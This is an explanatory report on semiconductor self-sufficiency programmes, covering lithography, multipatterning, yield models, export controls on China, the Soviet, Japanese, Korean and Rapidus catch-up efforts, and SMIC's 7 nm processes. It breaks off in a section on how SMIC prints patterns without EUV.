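# Can state self-sufficiency programmes close the gap in advanced chipmaking, and how fast?

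## How advanced chips are made and how a gap is measured

Semiconductor self-sufficiency means making computer chips without depending on foreign firms for machines, materials or know-how. No country has it for advanced chips, which are made through a chain of companies in several countries. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the circuits, and most of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

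Several governments, including those of the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea, have tried to build advanced chip industries at home. China is trying now, while the United States and its allies refuse to sell it the best chipmaking machines. China's goal predates those restrictions. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2006 state plan that called for self-sufficiency in chips.

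How close a programme is to its goal depends largely on the measure used. A laboratory can make a working chip years before a factory can sell one, and a country can make millions of chips on machines it does not know how to build.

### From wafer to packaged chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds many identical chips layer by layer on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle. In deposition, a machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when ultraviolet light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a plate carrying the layer's pattern (the reticle, or mask) and shrinks the image onto the resist. With the usual kind of resist, the exposed areas become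 soluble and a developer washes them away. Etching, with gases or in a chemical bath, then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. If the layer contains transistors, the switches that do the computing, another machine may fire ions into the silicon to set how well it conducts.

The cycle then repeats, building up dozens of layers. According to Li, the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months. Throughout, other machines measure and inspect the wafer to check that lines are the right width, that each layer aligns with the one below, and that no stray particle has ruined a circuit. A diamond saw then cuts the finished wafer into separate chips. A packaging plant mounts each chip on a base that carries signals in and out, and fits a metal lid to draw off heat. For an AI processor, packaging also includes connecting the chip to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory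 (HBM) beside it.

A fully self-sufficient country would need its own machines for each of these steps, and its own resists, gases and spare parts. Lithography gets most of the attention because it determines how small the features on a chip can be, and because one company, ASML, has so much of the market. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts developments in AI, puts ASML's share at 98.7% for one of the two most advanced kinds of machine and 100% for the other in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

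### What a node name means

Chipmakers label each generation of their process, called a node, with a length such as 7 nm. Up to the mid-1990s, the label matched the gate length, which is the distance between the two ends of a transistor. It also roughly matched the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. After that, the label and these dimensions diverged. Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* that transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. When Intel launched its 22 nm process in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm, and the fins (thin upright slivers of silicon that carry the current) were 8 nm wide.

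The node name still loosely indicates transistor density. A process at the 7 nm node fits about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. Each new node traditionally shrank features by 30% in both directions, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number that fit. But each company chooses its own labels, so two "7 nm" processes may not be equally good.

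For lithography, the spacing between features matters more than the node's name. Moore cites an industry roadmap in which the 5 nm node has gates spaced 48 nm apart and wires spaced 36 nm apart. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and 5 nm production in 2020, and it now makes chips at the 2 nm node.

### Dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV

A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

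CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD (critical dimension) is the feature size and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the other process factors, and ASML gives its physical lower limit as 0.25. To print smaller features, a toolmaker can shorten the wavelength or increase the numerical aperture, and a chipmaker can lower k1 towards that limit.

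Dry DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the highest-resolution models, and have air between the lens and the wafer, which prevents the numerical aperture from exceeding 1. Immersion DUV machines use the same light but fill the gap with water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb this light, including lenses, so the machines must focus it with mirrors and keep the whole optical path in a vacuum. Each mirror has over 100 layers and is so smooth that, according to ASML, if it were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be 1 mm tall.

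| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | below 1 | above 48 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV (the newest model) | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

No fab works at the theoretical limit. ITRS (2015), a roadmap that the chip industry used to draw up jointly, gives the same 36 nm half-pitch as the table but puts the practical limit of immersion at about 40 nm. Below that, the process has almost no margin for error and cannot print the ends of lines or bends in them. A half-pitch of 40 nm means wires 80 nm apart, centre to centre, which is the spacing Intel's 22 nm process used. The 5 nm node, with wires 36 nm apart, needs more than twice as many lines in the same space.

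### Multipatterning and its price

Fabs get past the limit of immersion machines by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. In the more obvious of the two main methods, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the missing lines in the gaps.

The alternative uses the lithography machine only once for the basic lines. The fab prints a set of lines, deposits a film over them, and etches the film so that it remains only on the side walls. Then it removes the original lines. Each leaves two thin walls, so the number of lines doubles, and a second round doubles it again. In theory, this reduces a spacing of 80 nm to 40 nm and then to 20 nm. Deposition and etching machines perform most of the extra steps.

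Circuits are more than parallel lines, so the theoretical number of exposures is too low. Michael Lercel of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that double patterning reaches a 38 nm spacing only for plain lines, and that any other shape takes more exposures. Chipmakers have to cut the lines into segments, for instance, and each set of cuts needs its own mask. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reported in 2016 that, by ASML's count, a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with immersion machines and 9 with EUV alone. ASML sells EUV machines, so its comparison may favour them, but nobody in the industry seems to doubt that EUV needs fewer steps.

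The extra passes take machine time. A scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour finishes only about 80 an hour on a layer that needs four passes, so the fab must buy more scanners or make fewer chips. The extra passes also make the result depend heavily on overlay, which is how accurately one printed pattern lines up with another. If wires 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps are printed in two passes and the second lands 5 nm to one side, half the gaps shrink to 15 nm and the other half grow to 25 nm. Wires may then touch or interfere across the narrower gaps. The side-wall method avoids this error, but it needs very even films and etching, and the cuts still have to land in the right place.

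Still, the method works at 7 nm. TSMC planned its first 7 nm process around immersion machines, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its 7 nm chips the same way on imported ones. Smaller nodes are possible in principle. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi patterning problems grow* estimated that the 16 and 14 nm nodes need double patterning, 7 nm needs quadruple and 5 nm perhaps octuple, which engineers at the time regarded as a nightmare.

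### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it supposes that defects fall on the wafer at random, D of them per square centimetre, and that a single defect kills a chip. A chip with area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none at all is

Y = e^(−AD)

At a defect density of D = 0.5 per cm², a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of Y = e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and a 6 cm² AI chip has a yield of Y = e^(−3), or about 5%. If we ignore the waste around the edge, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 of the phone chips, of which about 430 would work, or about 118 of the AI chips, of which about six would work. Reducing the defect density to 0.1 raises the phone chip's yield to 90% and the AI chip's to 55%. A fab that is still learning can therefore make phone chips at a reasonable yield well before it can make large AI chips at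 an acceptable cost.

More AI chips are usable than the formula suggests. Each chip contains many copies of the same computing unit, and designers include more than the product needs, so the manufacturer can switch off faulty copies and still sell the chip. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large chips free of defects than a random scatter would.

Multipatterning lowers yield because each added step can introduce defects. Suppose, for illustration, that each lithography step leaves 99% of chips unharmed. After 9 steps 91% survive, and after 34 steps 71%. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports industry insiders' estimate that advanced chips made on older lithography machines have a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If both figures refer to chips of the same size, the formula implies roughly four times as many fatal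 defects per square centimetre. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the insiders are unnamed and the factories publish no yields.

### From laboratory light to volume production

News reports often announce that a country "has" a machine. It helps to ask which of four stages the machine has reached.

- Laboratory light. A light source produces the right wavelength, perhaps at a fraction of the necessary power. It has printed nothing.
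- Prototype. Source, optics and moving stages work together as one machine and can print a pattern on a wafer, however slowly.
- Customer trials. Chipmakers install machines in their fabs and run test wafers through them. Engineers on both sides learn why wafers fail, and they work on throughput (wafers per hour), overlay and the hours lost to breakdowns.
- Volume production. The fab sells what comes off the line, week after week, at a usable yield and throughput.

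The stages can be many years apart. AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could fairly be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so a forecast of a "pre-commercial" machine could refer to almost any point in a 13-year span. Even a machine from late in that span can fall well short of what production requires. In 2016, ASML's EUV machines were already in customers' fabs, where they processed 75 wafers an hour and were available 70% to 80% of the time, but their light sources produced 80 watts and chipmakers wanted 250 before they would put the machines into production.

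A machine that becomes reliable one year too late may also have to wait for the next node, because chipmakers settle their methods early. Greg McIntyre of Imec, a Belgian research centre, told Semiconductor Engineering that a foundry fixes the main choices about two years before it starts trial production at a new node.

### Three measures of a gap

The gap in years is the time between the leading firm reaching a milestone and a follower reaching the same one. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018, so a foundry that starts in 2028 is ten years behind on this measure. The comparison is only fair if both firms are at the same stage, because comparing a follower's prototype with the leader's volume production makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

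The gap in quantity is the difference in output over a period, such as the number of machines delivered or working chips made in a year. Working chips are a better unit than wafers because a fab with half the yield needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of them.

The degree of independence is the share of production that uses no foreign tools or parts. A chip made in China may come from a fab full of Dutch and American machines. A tool is domestic if a firm from the country concerned built it, even if it contains a foreign lens or laser, and fully domestic only if it has no foreign parts.

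These measures give very different results for China's new immersion machine. According to July 2026 press reports collected in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the state-owned firm Shanghai Aishengna has begun making such machines in small numbers. SMIC had been testing an earlier version since September 2025. The Financial Times likened that version to an ASML model from 2008, which puts the gap at about 17 years. This may understate the gap, because the Chinese machine was still on trial while ASML's was already on sale. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026, about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion systems ASML deploys in a typical year. Many of the critical components come from Japan, so as far as outsiders can tell, none of the machines is fully domestic.

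One measure can also improve without the others. Aishengna reportedly plans to deliver about 20 machines in 2027. That would raise its output to about 15% of ASML's, but the design would be no more modern, and China would be no more independent if the parts still came from Japan. Neither Aishengna nor SMIC has confirmed the reports, and no throughput or overlay figures are public.

### The export controls on China

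Foreign parts and machines are a weakness only if someone can withhold them. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have done so in stages:

- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group that also designs chips, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell US goods to firms on this list.
- July 2019: The Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. No EUV machine has entered China since the controls began.
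- December 2020: SMIC joined the Entity List. The restriction covered equipment that only chips at 10 nm and below require.
- October 2022: The United States issued much broader rules. Some of them applied to all of China instead of to named firms, and they restricted the help that American citizens and residents could give to advanced chipmaking there.
- December 2022: YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, joined the Entity List.
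- 2023: The Netherlands extended its curbs from EUV to the best immersion DUV machines, and Japan brought in equipment controls of its own.
- December 2024: The United States made its last substantive update to the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment before a long pause, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* described in June 2026.
- November 2026: A new Commerce Department rule took a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using large clusters of AI chips remotely. It concerns access to chips and leaves chipmaking machines alone.

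Export controls still leave two large openings. China can import one ASML immersion lithography model capable of making 7 nm chips, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch licensing. Dutch and Japanese firms are also still allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, although American toolmakers are barred from doing so.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims at both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original text would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also make refusal the default for licences to send equipment, spare parts or technical support to five named companies: SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would extend its own rules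 to foreign-made machines. An early amendment dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools.

Supporters argue that only a ban this wide can stop China from making advanced AI chips. Hindustan Times, the Dutch government and the European Commission counter that the ban would reduce the sales that fund Western toolmakers' research and would push Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers faster. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends largely on how soon Chinese machines become good enough to buy.

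By July 2026 the MATCH Act's supporters planned to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to attach three export-control measures to that bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the last senator whose consent they needed gave it in early December. An earlier text would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. Accounts of the grace period for allies now differ, with Hindustan Times giving eight months instead of 150 days. As of 5 December 2026 Congress had not voted on the final package, and the MATCH Act was not yet law.

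## Earlier programmes in the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea

The Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea all started making chips well behind the United States. Japanese firms were outselling American ones by the mid-1980s, and Samsung of South Korea took the lead in memory chips about a decade after entering that business. The Soviet Union spent a quarter of a century copying Western chips and was still about five years behind in 1987.

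### The Soviet decision to copy

The centre of the Soviet chip industry was Zelenograd, a closed town near Moscow. Asia Times (2022) traces the town's origins partly to Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had spied for Moscow and fled when the FBI was about to arrest Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up their proposal and centred the effort to catch up in electronics there.

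Soviet officials soon chose to copy American chips. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Soviet semiconductor expert Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on the American market. Alexander Shokin, the bureaucrat in charge of microelectronics, showed it to a group of engineers and told them to copy it. Their successors copied Intel's 8080A processor and reused its part number.

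Copying a chip also requires machines to make it, which the West tried to withhold. The United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom in January 1950 to agree on what their companies could not sell to Communist countries. Its list included computers and microelectronics, and members revised it every few years until CoCom closed in 1994, according to The Insider. In an undated paper, the CIA judged that CoCom and America's own rules had so far kept the Soviet Union from getting the technology for mass-producing chips.

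Moscow responded by buying and stealing Western technology. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reports that a state committee for science and technology supervised legal purchases and asked the intelligence services to obtain in secret what it could not get openly. A fuller account, in a Pentagon white paper of September 1985 enclosed with Gates's *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), describes two programmes. In one, the commission in charge of weapons production asked spies and trade officials for single machines, samples and documents to copy. In the other, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk through middlemen, who used false paperwork, dummy firms and smuggling.

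According to the white paper, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in about ten years. In one year in the early 1970s, they illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and 10 mask aligners, the lithography machines of the time. Some deals may have covered an entire production line.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

In 1958 the Soviet Union made $26.7 million worth of semiconductor devices and the United States made $228.7 million, according to the CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR*. The agency's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) found that the Communist countries had not significantly narrowed the American lead.

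The gap then seems to have shrunk. The white paper that Gates sent out puts the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six in 1985, and attributes most of the change to the smuggled equipment. The paper was meant to win support for tighter controls, which was a reason to emphasise the equipment's effect. But the CIA's secret estimates for the 1980s were similar. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag at three to five years in memory chips and four to six in microprocessors.

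Those figures compare the dates when each country first delivered a product. The CIA could not account for quality and production volume, but said that doing so would add at least several years to the American lead. It also expected the gap to widen. Soviet copies of American microprocessors had appeared four to seven years after the originals, with no sign that the delay was getting shorter.

By 1987 the lag had stopped shrinking. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which records the findings of a conference of outside experts, put Soviet microelectronics at least two generations, or about five years, behind the United States and Japan. The experts expected Soviet information technology as a whole to be five to ten years behind in 1995, about the same lag as in 1987.

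### Why copying did not close the gap

A country that copies foreign chips can start only once the originals exist, and by the time its copies are in production, the leading firms have moved on to newer designs. The Soviets probably had samples of a memory chip holding 64 kilobits (64K) by the early 1980s. By 1985, American and Japanese firms were producing 256K chips and had prototypes with four times that capacity. The CIA did not expect the Soviets to produce 256K chips until late in the decade.

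Copying also got harder as chips became more complex. An engineer can photograph a chip layer by layer and trace its wiring, but by the mid-1980s that meant following hundreds of thousands of connections. Even a perfect tracing doesn't show the temperatures, gases and timings used to make the layers. The CIA's conference concluded that even a successful follower strategy would leave the Soviet Union at least one generation behind.

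Soviet factories struggled with production even when they had imported equipment. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in wires with a magnetic coating. The company stopped making this type of memory itself the same year. The Yerevan plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

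Soviet factories also struggled to make chips reliably. In the early 1970s, according to the CIA, workers had to strip three unfinished computers for components to get one that ran properly. Soviet designers often spread a processor over several simple chips because their fabs could not reliably make single-chip processors. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* (2022) recounts that, a decade or so later, very low yields hampered the Zelenograd firm Angstrem's attempt to produce a new memory chip.

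Better yields come partly from practice. American manufacturers said that high volumes had helped them find out quickly which steps ruined chips. Soviet fabs got little practice because they had few civilian customers. The CIA estimated that civilian users needed at most 10% of the integrated circuits the country made in 1972, whereas in the West in the 1980s defence took only about 3% of chips. Western firms sold over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

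The planned economy made all of this worse. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process, secrecy kept laboratories from learning what others had done, and design institutes sometimes produced chips that the factories then had to redesign. Even so, the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, which needed only small numbers and could bear a high cost. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* describes how Zelenograd's dependence on military orders proved ruinous when those orders collapsed in the early 1990s.

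### Russia's present lithography effort

Russia, again cut off from Western equipment by sanctions, is now trying to build its own lithography machines. The first series-built model, for 350 nm chips, should reach a customer in December 2026 (Dexter, *Россия запускает литографы в серию*, 2026). The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre also has a prototype for 130 nm, a node Intel adopted in 2001. CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026) reports that the centre completed this stage in August, five months late, and plans to sign series delivery contracts in 2027. The whole project has a budget of 5.7 billion roubles (about $70 million). Much of the machine comes from Planar, a company in Belarus, and a Russian firm built the laser. Anton Alikhanov, the industry minister, told RIA Novosti that development was nearing completion (*Алиханов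 рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*, 2026), but Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* considers volume production unlikely before 2029, which would be 28 years after Intel. The official targets of 28 nm in 2027 and 14 nm in 2030 (Soha, *Nga vừa gia nhập Top quốc gia làm chủ công nghệ*) are hard to take seriously on this record.

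### Japan's VLSI project

Japan had a working chip industry by the mid-1970s, with large electronics companies that could buy American machines and license American patents. It fully opened its market to imported chips in 1974 under American pressure. The government feared that IBM's next computers would use chips that no Japanese firm could make, and in 1976 it brought five rival companies into a joint research programme for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with many thousands of transistors.

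The five companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts spending over four years at about 70 billion yen, roughly $280 million at the time, of which the state paid 29 billion yen. Elsewhere the museum gives a total of 110 billion yen and dates the start to 1975. According to the museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the companies and a government institute, the Electrotechnical Laboratory, sent researchers to a joint laboratory. They worked there on problems that all five companies shared, mainly fine patterning but also silicon crystals, processing and testing. Each company kept its product designs to itself, and most of the money went to work in the companies' own laboratories.

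The clearest results were in lithography equipment. Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu helped develop three types of electron-beam machine, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates to 1978 and 1979. These machines draw a pattern with a beam of electrons, which is too slow for printing wafers in quantity but works well for making the masks that optical machines use. The researchers had a head start because Yasuo Tarui, who led the joint laboratory, had built an electron-beam machine with the toolmaker JEOL in 1967, according to the museum's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*. The project also supported optical lithography. Nikon, a camera maker, developed a stepper, a machine that prints a wafer one small field at a time, and began selling it in 1980. By the mid-1980s Nikon had overtaken its American rivals.

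In the early 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. Every manufacturer makes DRAM to much the same specification, so buyers choose on price and reliability. In 1980 a Hewlett-Packard executive, Richard Anderson, reported that Japanese DRAMs failed far less often than American ones. By the end of 1981 Japanese companies had about 70% of the market for the new 64K chip, and in 1985 Intel left the DRAM business. American firms had dominated the whole chip market in the early 1970s, but in 1987 the CIA put their share of sales outside the Communist countries at 39% and Japan's at 42%.

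It is uncertain how much of this was due to the VLSI project. American politicians blamed it for their industry's losses, and it helped create Japanese suppliers of lithography machines. But the five companies were already capable manufacturers. They could raise capital easily, so they kept building fabs during slumps, and their own computer, television and video-recorder divisions bought chips in large numbers. The government contributed 29 billion yen over four years, which was small compared with what the companies spent themselves.

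### Samsung's entry into DRAM

Samsung started much further back than the Japanese firms. Until the early 1980s its chip business made simple parts for watches and televisions. In 1983 the group's founder, Lee Byung-chul, committed the business to DRAM. Samsung licensed the design of a 64K chip from Micron, a small American company that needed cash, and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the American industry. It had working chips by the end of the year, about four years after the leaders, and began volume production in 1984.

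Samsung entered the market as a glut was driving the price of a 64K DRAM from several dollars to well under one, less than the chip cost Samsung to make. The company lost money on chips for several years, but it used money from its other businesses to cover the losses and kept building fabs. Then a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the price of Japanese DRAMs, and demand recovered just as Samsung had new capacity to sell.

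Samsung's delay got shorter with each generation. It had a working 1-megabit chip in 1986, about a year behind the leaders, and a 4-megabit chip in 1988, about six months behind. In 1992 it was the first to show a working 64-megabit DRAM, and around the same time it became the world's largest DRAM maker. The later dates are for working chips, not volume production, but Samsung's market share is evidence that production followed.

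Samsung closed the gap in both technology and production volume but still depended on foreign equipment. Its fabs used American and Japanese machines, and its most advanced fabs now need machines from ASML. Of the three countries, only Japan also built competitive lithography machines.

### How fast chipmakers learn

Samsung's early losses would be expected of a newcomer to an industry where costs fall with practice. The standard measurement of this effect comes from Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which used quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Companies do not publish the cost of making each chip, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from prices and sales, using a model of how competing firms choose how much to produce.

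They found an average learning rate of 20%, meaning that each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a chip by a fifth. As a formula,

C = C₁ × E^(−0.32)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and E is experience, counted in chips. The exponent comes from the learning rate, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A firm also learns from its rivals, but a chip that a rival makes teaches it only a third as much as one of its own. Roughly, then,

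E = own output + ⅓ × other firms' output

Suppose a leader has made 100 million chips of some type and a latecomer one million. If the latecomer could learn only from its own production, its cost per chip would be about 4.4 times the leader's. With the spillover, its experience is equivalent to making about 34 million chips, and its cost is only 1.4 times the leader's. In a market where prices fall close to the leader's cost, the latecomer would still sell at a loss, and somebody has to cover that loss until volume grows.

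The example is only an illustrative calculation, but its hundredfold difference in output is the smaller of the gaps that the CIA suspected in microprocessors. Soviet fabs probably also learned less from other chipmakers, because smuggled equipment came without the engineers who knew how to tune it. Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge passed between countries as easily as within them, but they studied firms that bought machines from the same suppliers, sold to the same customers and could hire each other's staff.

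Their data also showed that little of what firms learned on one generation of chip carried over to the next, so each new generation gave newcomers another chance to start nearly level. Samsung's shrinking delays fit that pattern. Japanese firms learned no faster than firms elsewhere.

Later work revised the explanation of how fabs learn more than the estimated size of the effect. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields improve because engineers deliberately look for the causes of failure, and that production volume alone does little to improve them. Some of what engineers learn is specific to the site where they developed the process, and is lost when the company moves the process to another fab. A government can therefore keep a fab busy with subsidised orders and still see little improvement in yields, and a firm that buys a finished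 process has to relearn part of it.

### Rapidus

Japan is now testing this at the leading edge. Rapidus, founded in 2022, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, although Japanese firms' own logic processes had stopped at about 40 nm. It faces no export controls and has EUV machines. It bought its process from IBM, which develops chip technology but does not manufacture chips, as HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026) notes. State support is about 3 trillion yen, according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). Without adjusting for inflation, that is about a hundred times the subsidy for the VLSI project.

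Rapidus moved quickly at first. It started its pilot line in April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026), and by 10 July it had measured a working 2 nm transistor. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, has been harder to make. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, relaying a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says that the company missed a summer deadline for working SRAM and was dealing with contamination in its cleanroom. Each SRAM cell needs six transistors wired together, and a chip may hold hundreds of millions of cells, so making SRAM reveals defects that a test of single transistors misses. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and Rapidus keeps the details of its research confidential.

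In December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of high-performance chips for AI from the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making conventional 2 nm chips on the original date. An executive blamed extra requests from customers, which delayed the design kit, the rules and models that customers need to check that a fab can make their chip. ANSA dates TSMC's stable 2 nm production to the summer of 2026. If Rapidus keeps to its plan, it will start about a year and a half after TSMC reached stable production, and between five and six years after its founding.

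Rapidus will start with little to make, however. As of July 2026 it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to a large order (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). The biggest orders will probably be for the delayed AI chips, and orders for conventional chips will be small. On Irwin and Klenow's figures, such low volumes mean that Rapidus will learn slowly and have high costs while TSMC's lead in experience grows. IBM cannot teach Rapidus how to run the process in volume because it has not done so itself.

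### Access, customers and starting skill

| Programme | Access to foreign technology | Customers | Skill at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Largely covert | Mainly the military | Strong science, weak manufacturing | About five years behind in 1987 |
| Japan | Open | Large home market and exports | Experienced chip and camera makers | Ahead in total sales by the mid-1980s |
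| Samsung | Open, with a licensed design | Mainly exports | Simple chips only | First in DRAM around 1992 |
| Rapidus | Open, with EUV and a licensed process | No large committed order by July 2026 | New firm, IBM research process | Pilot line only |

Initial technical skill seems to be the least important factor over a decade. Samsung had little in 1983 and bought or built the rest, while the Soviet Union had excellent physicists throughout but never achieved good chip yields. Rapidus is now finding that money is not enough either.

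The effects of access and customers are harder to separate, because Japan and Samsung had both and the Soviet Union had neither in full. The Soviet case still suggests that machines alone do not close a gap. The Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 machines and a steady supply of designs to copy, which may have halved its lag but still left it about five years behind. Japanese and Korean firms had enough customers to learn from producing in volume, and competition gave them a reason to do so. Central planning could also account for much of the Soviet failure, regardless of what the country had been able to buy.

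China has a large commercial market at home and restricted access to the best machines. None of the four earlier programmes had both, so they are an uncertain guide to how far China can get.

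## SMIC's advanced chips made with imported machines

SMIC prints its 7 nm chips on ASML's immersion lithography machines and does much of the remaining work on American and Japanese equipment. It has more access to foreign equipment than the Soviet fabs, which relied on smugglers, but less than Samsung, which could buy any machine it could afford.

### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC says little about its most advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy a new phone, slice through its processor and measure the layers under an electron microscope.

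SMIC announced its 14 nm process, which went into volume production in late 2019. Huawei's Kirin 710A, a mid-range phone processor, followed in 2020. TSMC had begun production on its equivalent 16 nm process in 2015.

The first evidence of a 7 nm process at SMIC was a Bitcoin-mining chip. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, reported on it in July 2022, about a year after the chip went on sale. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls this first 7 nm process N+1. Mining chips are an easy first product because they are small, so many escape defects even on a bad wafer, and because they repeat one simple circuit that needs little memory.

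The Kirin 9000S, which Huawei launched in the Mate 60 phone in August 2023, was much stronger evidence of SMIC's ability to make advanced chips. SMIC made it on its next process, N+2. A flagship phone processor is far larger and more varied than a mining chip, and Huawei needed millions of them. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC at that point. The chip was a step back in process for Huawei, because TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 flagship processor at 5 nm before American rules ended that supply.

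SMIC's N+3 process arrived in November 2025 with the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. The following month, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from the chip's dimensions.

| SMIC process | First chip to prove it | On sale | TSMC's nearest equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Kirin 710A | 2020 (production from 2019) | 16 nm, 2015 | About 4 years |
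| N+1 | Bitcoin-mining chip | 2021 | 7 nm (N7), 2018 | About 3 years |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S | 2023 | 7 nm (N7), 2018 | About 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 2025 | 6 nm (N6), 2020 | About 5 years |

The three-year delay for N+1 is misleading because TSMC was already making complete phone processors at 7 nm in 2018. For phone processors, SMIC's delay has stayed at about five years since 2023, slightly longer than at 14 nm. Huawei's newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026 and apparently still uses N+3.

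### Printing the patterns without EUV

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. SMIC's process for the Kirin is about as dense as N6, but TSMC uses EUV for part of N6.

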